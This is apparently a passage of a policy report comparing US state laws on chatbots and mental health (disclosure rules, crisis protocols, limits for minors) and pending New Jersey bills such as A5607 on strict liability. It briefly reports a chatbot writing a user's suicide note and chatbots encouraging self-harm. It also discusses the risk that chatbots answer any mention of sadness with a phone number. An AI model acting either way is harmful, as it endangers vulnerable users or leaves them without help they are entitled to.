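A disclosure rule legally requires that users be told they are talking to a machine. A crisis protocol is a required procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. New York and California each passed a law with both requirements in 2025, but the two laws cover different sets of chatbots.

New York's law covers AI companions. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines these as systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

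- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct reply
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The definition excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a company that offers an AI companion to tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, though the company need not do so more than once a day. In a long conversation, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The company must also make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000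 per day for a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. The law took effect on November 5, 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with many smart speakers and video game characters. New York's rule depends on what the maker designed a chatbot to do rather than on what it can do.

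Adults in California must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Users the company knows are minors must always get one, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break. The crisis protocol applies to users of all ages. It must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also publish the protocol's details.

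The two states enforce these duties differently. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Most of California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

### Data protection

Utah permits mental health chatbots but limits what their suppliers may do with the conversations. A supplier may not use what someone types to choose which advertisements to show them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). It may advertise a product during a conversation only if the chatbot clearly labels it as an advertisement. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) still allows the chatbot to recommend a licensed therapist, even a specific one. It also requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI before the user can start.

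The law also bans the sale of identifiable health data (Aldhalimi, 2026, *Governing AI for Mental Health*). The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, the lowest of the fixed penalties described here. The law took effect on May 7, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

Utah takes an unusual approach to clinical safety by giving companies that adopt safety protocols a legal defense if the state accuses them of a violation. Aldhalimi points out that this makes the protocols voluntary. To use the defense, a company must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement.

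### Limits on design for minors

The newest laws restrict how a chatbot may behave with users under 18 and cover many more chatbots. Connecticut enacted Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. Its chatbot provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* reports that they apply to any AI model that simulates human conversation in natural language. Companies must have a protocol for users of any age who express thoughts of self-harm. For minors, the act also prohibits certain kinds of output, including sexual content.

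New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on October 28, 2026, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Chatbots may not, for example:

- suggest that they are human or have emotions
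- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user
- flatter the user or offer personal opinions
- use information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid professional help
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating

Companies must check users' ages before offering any of these features, and they can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. California took a different approach in September 2026. It now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

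### One conversation under eight laws

Suppose an adult who uses ChatGPT mostly for work writes that everything feels hopeless. Several messages later, the user mentions thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT responds kindly and never claims to be a therapist. The table shows how each state's law would apply if the user lived there.

| Law | Does it cover the conversation? | What it requires after the user mentions suicide |
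|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy ban | Probably not | Nothing specific |
| Nevada therapy ban | Only if the company or chatbot claims to offer care | Nothing specific |
| California AB 489 | Only if the chatbot implies a license | Nothing specific |
| Utah data law | Probably not | Nothing specific |
| New York companion law | Doubtful | Referral to a crisis service |
| California SB 243 | Probably | Referral, and no content about suicide or self-harm |
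| Connecticut act | Yes, from January 2027 | A response under the company's protocol |
| New York law on minors | Yes, from January 2027, until the company has checked the user's age | No content that promotes or facilitates suicide |

Illinois's ban is the hardest to interpret. A comforting reply might "improve" someone's mental health, which is part of the act's definition of therapy. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy, and *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) describes the act as a ban on chatbots designed or marketed for that purpose. Even if the act did apply, it contains no instructions for a crisis. Nevada's "specifically programmed" test more clearly excludes a general-purpose chatbot.

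OpenAI could argue that New York's companion law doesn't cover ChatGPT. ChatGPT can remember past conversations and discuss personal matters, but the state would also have to show that it asks unprompted questions about feelings and that OpenAI designed it to simulate a relationship. OpenAI could add that it markets ChatGPT for research and efficiency. These arguments would be much weaker in California, because many people evidently find ChatGPT capable of meeting a social need and don't use it only for work. Still, JCOTS notes that some analysts think California's long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

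None of the eight laws specifically requires a response to the first message. The crisis protocols in New York, California and Connecticut apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and hopelessness alone may not trigger them. New York's "reasonable efforts" might include recognizing hints, such as the euphemism that three chatbots missed in Clark's test, but the statute doesn't set a standard for detection.

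The laws also differ in what they require after the referral. ChatGPT referred Sophie Rottenberg to the 988 line but later wrote her suicide note. The referral would have met the most specific duty in New York's protocol. If California's law had been in force and had applied to her, its broader duty to prevent content about suicide would probably have covered the note.

New York's law on minors would affect this adult in a way legislators may not have intended. Until OpenAI checks the user's age, ChatGPT must follow the limits written for children. If the user had described a suicide attempt a week earlier, ChatGPT couldn't use that information, since it came from a previous session. The law has no express exception for safety. Once the company confirms the user is an adult, none of the 12 limits applies, not even the one on content that promotes suicide.

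### Objections and replies

#### Unclear definitions

Participants in a June 2026 workshop at Stanford HAI could not identify any broad agreement on what counts as a mental health AI tool, or on where a wellness feature becomes a clinical one. A narrow definition leaves out ChatGPT. JCOTS concludes that it makes little sense for policy to separate AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design.

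New York's second law avoids that problem by covering almost every chatbot, but its list of forbidden behavior is vague. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". It is unclear, for example, whether a chatbot that tells a struggling student "good question" is flattering them.

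New York's new law lets the attorney general write rules to fill in the details, but many states have no agency with the technical knowledge to do this well. JCOTS suggests that Virginia cover all chatbots and exempt those with demonstrated safeguards or built-in limits, such as a three-hour cap on conversations. An official could check a cap like that much more easily than a company's intentions.

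#### Free speech

Companies may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech, or protects users' right to receive them. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups have already called New York's new law unconstitutionally vague and overly broad. In August, JCOTS thought it too early to tell whether anyone would challenge state chatbot laws in court on free speech grounds.

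The objection is much stronger against some types of rule than others. A ban on falsely claiming to hold a license applies a long-standing restriction on people to machines, while a ban on "personal opinions" covers ordinary conversation on almost any subject. JCOTS recommends that legislators regulate design features rather than content. This should help rules on break reminders or memory withstand the objection, but it helps less with rules on sycophancy, because a chatbot's flattery consists entirely of words.

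#### Uneven protection across states

A chatbot that can legally offer therapeutic support in Utah would need changes before its supplier could offer it in Nevada, and a user in a state without such laws may have almost no protection. Aldhalimi finds that rules can also be uneven within a state. Illinois leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist who use the same AI tool with the same patient face different legal risks. An agreement among 43 jurisdictions now allows psychologists to treat patients online in several states, but those who do must follow several sets of rules.

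Aldhalimi's remedy is a federal minimum that states could add to. Congress hasn't passed one, so a state that waits for it leaves its residents with only their current protection. The differences between state laws may also shrink without federal legislation. JCOTS lists seven states, including Connecticut, Colorado and Washington, that modeled chatbot proposals on California's SB 243. Copying makes compliance easier, but it also spreads any weaknesses in the original. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions at the industry's request.

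#### Reduced access

Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment before anyone has had the chance to develop it. NASW-NV, the social workers' association that campaigned for the ban, replies in *AI regulation in Nevada* that companies were selling "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Both can be right about different products. An exception for proven treatments would answer part of the objection, but Aldhalimi notes that Illinois has none, even for tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research. Stanford HAI adds that laws restricting how therapists use AI may, like the withdrawal of Ash, lead people to use general-purpose chatbots instead.

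Limits on design can also reduce access. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks Connecticut's act may work as a ban on chatbots for minors, because developers can't reliably prevent a language model from producing every forbidden output. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that covered fewer chatbots, partly over that concern. In New York, the trade group Tech:NYC objected that keeping children safe shouldn't cut them off from tools for learning, according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Supporters reply that the law removes dangerous features rather than the chatbot itself. That is true of its text, but a company that finds the limits too hard to meet could refuse to serve minors.

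### Do any of these rules work?

There is very little evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced harm. Most are about a year old or newer, and JCOTS warns legislators that they would be acting with "untested policy solutions". It still recommends legislation, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies did little to prevent harm.

Disclosure rules are popular and cheap, but research by the nonprofit Data & Society gives reason to doubt that they do much. Its researchers spent more than a year interviewing people who use chatbots for emotional support, along with therapists and developers. Oduro reports that the users generally knew they were talking to a machine and found comfort in it anyway, so a notice would have told most of them nothing new. A notice might still help the few people who come to believe a chatbot is alive, though interviews like these can't show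 how many there are. Oduro would replace one-time notices with regular reminders of a chatbot's limitations and mental health risks, especially during emotionally heavy exchanges.

Crisis protocols address a more serious danger. Stanford HAI lists them among the measures with broad support, along with data protection, transparency and parental controls. A referral alone is not always enough. Rottenberg died despite receiving one, and OpenAI says Adam Raine had also received referrals before his death. But individual cases can't show how often referrals succeed.

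When New York's companion law took effect, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez said companies were already changing their policies, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. The law may have contributed, but OpenAI was also facing the Raine family's lawsuit by then. Chatbots' answers to questions about suicide had also improved between 2023 and 2024, before any of these laws existed.

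California should produce the first regular figures. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. The number could rise because chatbots are getting better at detecting suicidal users, because more users are suicidal, or because there are more false alarms. Oduro recommends that companies also report false alarms, missed cases and the time it takes to connect a user with a human, which would let a state tell these explanations apart.

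## New Jersey's bills and the limits on state law

New Jersey still has no rules written specifically about chatbots and mental health. Rutgers Health said in its announcement that the state "has no regulations around the issue" of health-related AI, but companies that offer chatbots there already have to obey its general laws on fraud, privacy and defective products. Legislators have also proposed several bills specifically about chatbots.

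### What existing law covers

New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act prohibits deception in the sale or advertising of goods and services. The state can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). A customer who can show a measurable loss can sue for three times that loss, plus legal fees. A company that falsely advertises its app as a licensed psychologist probably already violates the act. The act is much less useful to someone who got bad advice from a free chatbot, because that person may have lost no money and the company may never have claimed that its chatbot could treat anyone.

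Professional licensing law has a similar gap. New Jersey requires psychologists and counselors to be licensed, but legislators wrote that requirement for people. A court might decide that a company whose chatbot comforts a depressed user is practicing psychology without a license, but that would be a novel reading of the law. The case is easier to make when a chatbot claims to be a psychiatrist, and Pennsylvania's medical board has already sued over one that did.

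Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three online safety laws for children on August 11, 2026. One of them, the New Jersey Kids Code Act, requires some online services to limit the data they collect from children, give them the strictest privacy settings by default and restrict features that keep them constantly engaged. It may apply to some chatbots that minors use, because it covers "certain online service providers" rather than social media companies alone. But the officials and advocates quoted in the governor's office's *New Laws Establish an Age-Appropriate Design Code and Social Media Research Center* talk mainly about social media and never mention chatbots. The other two create a university center to study social media and assign it research on warning labels. As the governor's office describes them, the three laws protect minors and set no rules for what a chatbot may tell a depressed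 user.

### Bills on advertising and disclosure

Four pending proposals are most relevant to the poll result. The table's last column shows whether each would change what a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT must do when an adult asks it for mental health advice.

| Bill | Main rule | Penalty | Latest recorded step | Would it change what ChatGPT must do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A799/S735 | No advertising an AI system as a licensed mental health professional | Up to $10,000, then up to $20,000 | Sent to committee in January 2026 | Only if OpenAI made such a claim |
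| A4732 | AI companions must give notice that they aren't human, at the start and every three hours | $15,000 per violation | On a second committee's agenda for September 17 | Probably not |
| A4730 | Businesses must disclose generative AI that a consumer could mistake for a human | Up to $10,000, then up to $20,000 | Cleared its first committee in March | Probably not |
| A5607 | Chatbots count as products under strict liability, and companies have new data duties | $5,000 per violation | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November | Yes, though mostly indirectly |

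A799 would bar anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in New Jersey from telling the public that the system is a licensed mental health professional or can act as one, according to BillTrack50's summary, *NJ A799* (2026). A violation would count as consumer fraud, so injured customers could seek triple damages. Two of the bill's Assembly sponsors wrote in The Link News (2026) that they wanted companies and professionals to use AI "with transparency and without harm".

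Assemblyman David Bailey gave a more alarming reason for an earlier version, telling KYW Newsradio in *NJ lawmakers warn of dangers of AI therapy, push for ban* that chatbots had encouraged people to harm themselves and others, and that people had done so. The bill doesn't address that concern well, because it would regulate what a company claims about its chatbot. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm without claiming a license would not violate it.

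The proposal has also moved slowly. Legislators introduced the earlier version in May 2025. KYW Newsradio reported that a committee had approved it, although FastDemocracy's *A 5603* (2025) lists no action after its introduction. Sponsors reintroduced the proposal in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting advertising artificial intelligence system as licensed mental health professional* (2026) lists no later step for the Senate version. A broader bill, A4733, has advanced further. It would prohibit advertising generative AI as able to practice any regulated profession, and it reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *A 4733* (2026).

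A4732 defines an AI companion by the same three features as New York's companion law. The text in LegiScan's *NJ A4732* (2026) leaves out New York's exemption for systems marketed for research or efficiency, so OpenAI would have one fewer argument that the bill doesn't cover ChatGPT. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

The more important difference from New York's law is that A4732 does not require a crisis protocol. An operator whose companion gave the required notices would comply even if the companion ignored a user who mentioned suicide. The bill cleared one committee in March and was on another's agenda in September, Shore News Network reports. A separate Senate bill that would set safety requirements for companion operators has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since June 18, according to LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026). The proposed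 Authentic Relationships Act would go much further and ban AI that simulates romantic or sexual relationships, according to BillTrack50.

A4730 would require a notice at the start of a commercial interaction if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. The requirement could apply to a clinic whose online intake assistant sounds like a receptionist, but it would rarely apply to ChatGPT, because few users think they are talking to a human.

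A4730 and A4732 belong to a package of five AI bills meant to keep people from what committee chair Chris Tully called "being duped or deceived" (quoted in Trapani, 2026, *NJ Assembly committee advances package of AI protection bills*). A third bill, A4731, would have licensing boards write rules on how their professions use generative AI. Those rules might apply to therapists but would not apply to OpenAI. Even if all these bills passed, an adult's conversation with ChatGPT about depression would be the same.

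### A5607 and strict liability

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, which reached the Assembly on October 5, 2026. It covers any program that simulates human conversation, with no exception for general-purpose chatbots. According to National Law Review, the bill could also apply to a business that merely puts another company's chatbot on its website.

The bill would make companies strictly liable for injuries their chatbots cause, which means they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless.

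New Jersey already applies strict liability to products, but an injured person must prove that the product was unsafe because of a manufacturing defect, a design defect or an inadequate warning. A company can defend its design by showing that no practical and technically feasible alternative existed. A5607 would make a chatbot provider liable for "any injury" a user suffers from the chatbot. National Law Review points out that the bill doesn't specify whether the user must still prove a defect or whether the company keeps its usual defenses.

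Suppose that a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, who then attempts suicide and is injured. What the user would have to prove in court depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the user must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and its carelessness caused the injury |
| Current product liability law | The chatbot was a defective product, and the defect caused the injury |
| A5607, read literally | Use of the chatbot caused the injury |

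All three rules require proof of cause, which can be the hardest part of a suicide case. In the Raine case, OpenAI points to ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help. Strict liability under A5607 would make such suits easier to bring, because a company could no longer use those referrals to show that it had been careful. But its lawyers could still use them to argue that the chatbot didn't cause the death, so the suits still wouldn't be easy to win.

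The bill would also settle whether a chatbot is a product, since companies often describe chatbots as services. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI to proceed, but the case ended in a settlement in January 2026. The ruling came early in the case, applied Florida law and doesn't bind courts in New Jersey.

Most of A5607's other provisions concern data. Companies could not:

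- use conversations to choose or tailor advertisements
- sell conversations, or in most cases keep them for more than two years
- train a model on an adult's conversations without that person's consent
- train a model on a minor's conversations, if they know or should know the user is under 18
- build a profile of a user's personality beyond what the user's own request requires
- present a chatbot's replies as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional

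The request for consent would have to be separate and plainly written, and refusing would have to be as easy as agreeing. Users would be able to download their conversations at any time.

Under the bill, if an adult told ChatGPT about panic attacks, OpenAI could not use the conversation to choose an advertisement and would need clear permission to train on it. The company would also have to assess ChatGPT every month for risks to users and reduce those risks under rules written by the attorney general. The rules could cover suicidal users, and the bill's definition of profiling leaves room for companies to scan conversations for safety reasons.

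Of the four bills, A5607 comes closest to what the poll asked about, but it doesn't directly regulate mental health advice. Its official statement, reprinted in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), lists no duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line and no standard for a good answer. Any change in how ChatGPT responds would come from OpenAI's fear of lawsuits or from rules the attorney general has yet to write.

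The sponsors based A5607 on the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The model bill also requires regular notices that a chatbot isn't a person and bars companies from giving conversations to the police without a proper warrant. Neither provision is in the official statement on A5607.

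#### The case for it

EPIC told the Assembly committee that chatbots are almost entirely unregulated and linked them to suicide, self-harm, delusions and unhealthy attachment. According to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams praised the bill's "robust liability framework". Beverly Brown Ruggia, who spoke for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, said the state couldn't rely on technology executives' promises. Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm in Britain, told Giella that a customer who gets bad advice cares only about who is responsible, not whether the advice came from a person or a model.

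A practical advantage of strict liability is that a grieving family doesn't have to prove the company was careless. The family can't easily find out why a language model wrote what it did, and even the company may not know. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to fix dangers that legislators haven't thought of, which a list of forbidden outputs wouldn't cover.

#### The case against it

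Among the committee's Republicans, Antwan McClellan voted against the bill and Paul Kanitra abstained after comparing its supporters to "cavemen" trying to stamp out fire. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted for it but said she had "certain reservations." Members also questioned whether the bill would be effective and where it would apply, which matters because people use chatbots across state lines.

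Lawyers have focused on the cost. A user harmed by a violation of the bill's privacy and operating rules could collect actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Scott Christie, a lawyer quoted in Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, expects awards of "hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions of dollars per lawsuit." Two hundred violations would total $1 million, and if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. Christie also says users would not have to prove harm. He may be overstating this, because the official statement limits these suits to a user "who has been harmed", though it doesn't define harm.

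Landes raises a different problem. To let users download their conversations, companies would have to store them, and a hacker or an opposing lawyer might get hold of them. These records could include very sensitive material, such as a year of messages about depression. The two-year limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The most worrying possibility for mental health is that companies would respond to unlimited liability by making chatbots refuse to discuss it. A chatbot that answered every mention of sadness with a phone number would carry less legal risk but would be useless to many people. A5607 could reduce that danger if it required proof of a defect, as current law does, or gave some protection to companies that meet a published safety standard. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, partly takes the second approach. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for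 failing to prevent certain harmful conduct, but it gives a defense to those that made reasonable efforts.

### From a committee vote to a law

A5607 passed the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee on October 19 by five to one, with one abstention. It still needs approval from the Appropriations Committee, the full Assembly and the Senate, and then the governor's signature. Legislators can still amend it. If it hasn't passed when the two-year session ends in January 2028, it expires and its sponsors have to start again, as those of A799 did.

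Similar proposals have failed in other states. In Illinois, a bill with nearly the same liability clause went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044*. In California, the legislature passed SB 903, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. The bill would have barred companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that Newsom found it too broad and invited a narrower version.

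The technology industry opposed SB 903 partly over access to care. TechNet, a trade group, argued that every California county has too few behavioral health workers and that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for tools that help patients get care faster, according to the Los Angeles Times article *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some* (2026). That objection concerned software used in clinics, so it is weaker against a bill about advertising or disclosure. Companies could also object to A5607 over the cost of lawsuits, and the Appropriations Committee would be receptive because it reviews bills for their fiscal effects.

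Industry opposition doesn't always win in New Jersey. Erin Popolo, who campaigned for the Kids Code Act after her daughter's suicide, said lobbyists had "fought for years" against such protections. But children's safety is unusually easy to unite behind. A bill that exposes every business with a customer service chatbot to strict liability would have many more opponents, including some with no connection to mental health.

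### Federal preemption

Even if New Jersey passes a law, the federal government could try to override it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. It also called for draft federal legislation that would preempt, or displace, conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety.

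An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The president needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress has yet to pass the legislation the president wants, and in July 2025, before the order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

States have kept legislating in the meantime. Connecticut enacted its chatbot law in May 2026, and New York enacted its second in October. The lawyers who reviewed AI psychotherapy laws for National Law Review after Newsom's veto expected new legislation in 2027. The order may have discouraged some legislators, but it hasn't stopped the larger states.

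New Jersey's bills are more exposed to preemption than the Kids Code Act, because they protect adults as well as children and so fall largely outside the proposed exception. A5607's geographic reach is also unclear, so a company could argue that the state was trying to regulate conversations that take place elsewhere. The Assembly could easily reduce that risk by limiting the bill to users in New Jersey. The Consumer Fraud Act, which applies to every kind of business, would be a much less likely target.

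### Do states follow majority opinion?

Koning called the poll result "a signal policymakers should heed." No New Jersey legislator appears to have cited the study publicly. The study can't have prompted most of the bills, because sponsors introduced A799, A4730 and A4732 before the Eagleton Center began its interviews. A5607 came after the university's announcement, but the model it follows dates from January 2026.

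Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. They found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. National polls include too few people from most states to show opinion in each one, so Lax and Phillips used the polls to estimate what different groups of people in each state thought, then weighted the estimates by each group's share of the state's population.

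But Lax and Phillips also found that the more support a policy had in a state, the more likely the state was to have it. Both findings would hold if, for instance, states usually adopted a policy only once support passed 65%. Law would follow opinion closely, but most states with support between 50% and 65% would lack a policy that their majority wanted. New Jersey's "nearly 6 in 10" would fall in that range. Policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that attracted more public attention, which may help chatbot bills as the lawsuits and news coverage continue.

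Later work suggests that part of the mismatch is delay. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw (2018) followed the states from 1936 to 2014 and found that policy moves toward public opinion gradually, with small changes adding up to large ones over many years. Much of the change came from officials adapting rather than from voters replacing them. Given this slow pace, the lack of a law by mid-November, less than eight months after the poll, is not a sign that legislators are ignoring the public.

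States may also act but do less than residents want. Gabor Simonovits, Andrew Guess and Jonathan Nagler (2019) found in *Responsiveness without Representation* that minimum wages were higher in states whose residents wanted them higher, but generally below what those residents preferred.

New Jersey moved faster on its recent laws for children, though legislators weakened one of them. A committee approved the three bills in February 2026, when one of them would have required warnings on social media platforms, with penalties of up to $250,000, according to WHYY's *New Jersey lawmakers move bills to address online safety for children*. In a Stockton University poll that spring, 91% of voters said social media has a major impact on children's mental health challenges, and 75% supported stronger regulations to protect children online, according to Callahan (2026), in *NJ voters strongly support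 social media regulations for kids, Stockton poll finds*. The governor signed the package six months after the committee vote. By then, legislators had replaced the warning requirement with an order to study whether warnings work, with a report due within 18 months. That change may be sensible, since the state shouldn't require warnings that have no effect.

These studies describe what states do, not what they should do. They give Koning's advice some support, because a legislature that matches the majority only half the time can't assume it already knows what residents want. But Lax and Phillips could count matches only because they asked about specific policies that a state either had or lacked, while the chatbot poll asked about regulation in general. If New Jersey enacted A4732 alone, legislators could say they had followed the majority, though an adult who told ChatGPT about suicidal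 thoughts would probably have no more legal protection than before.
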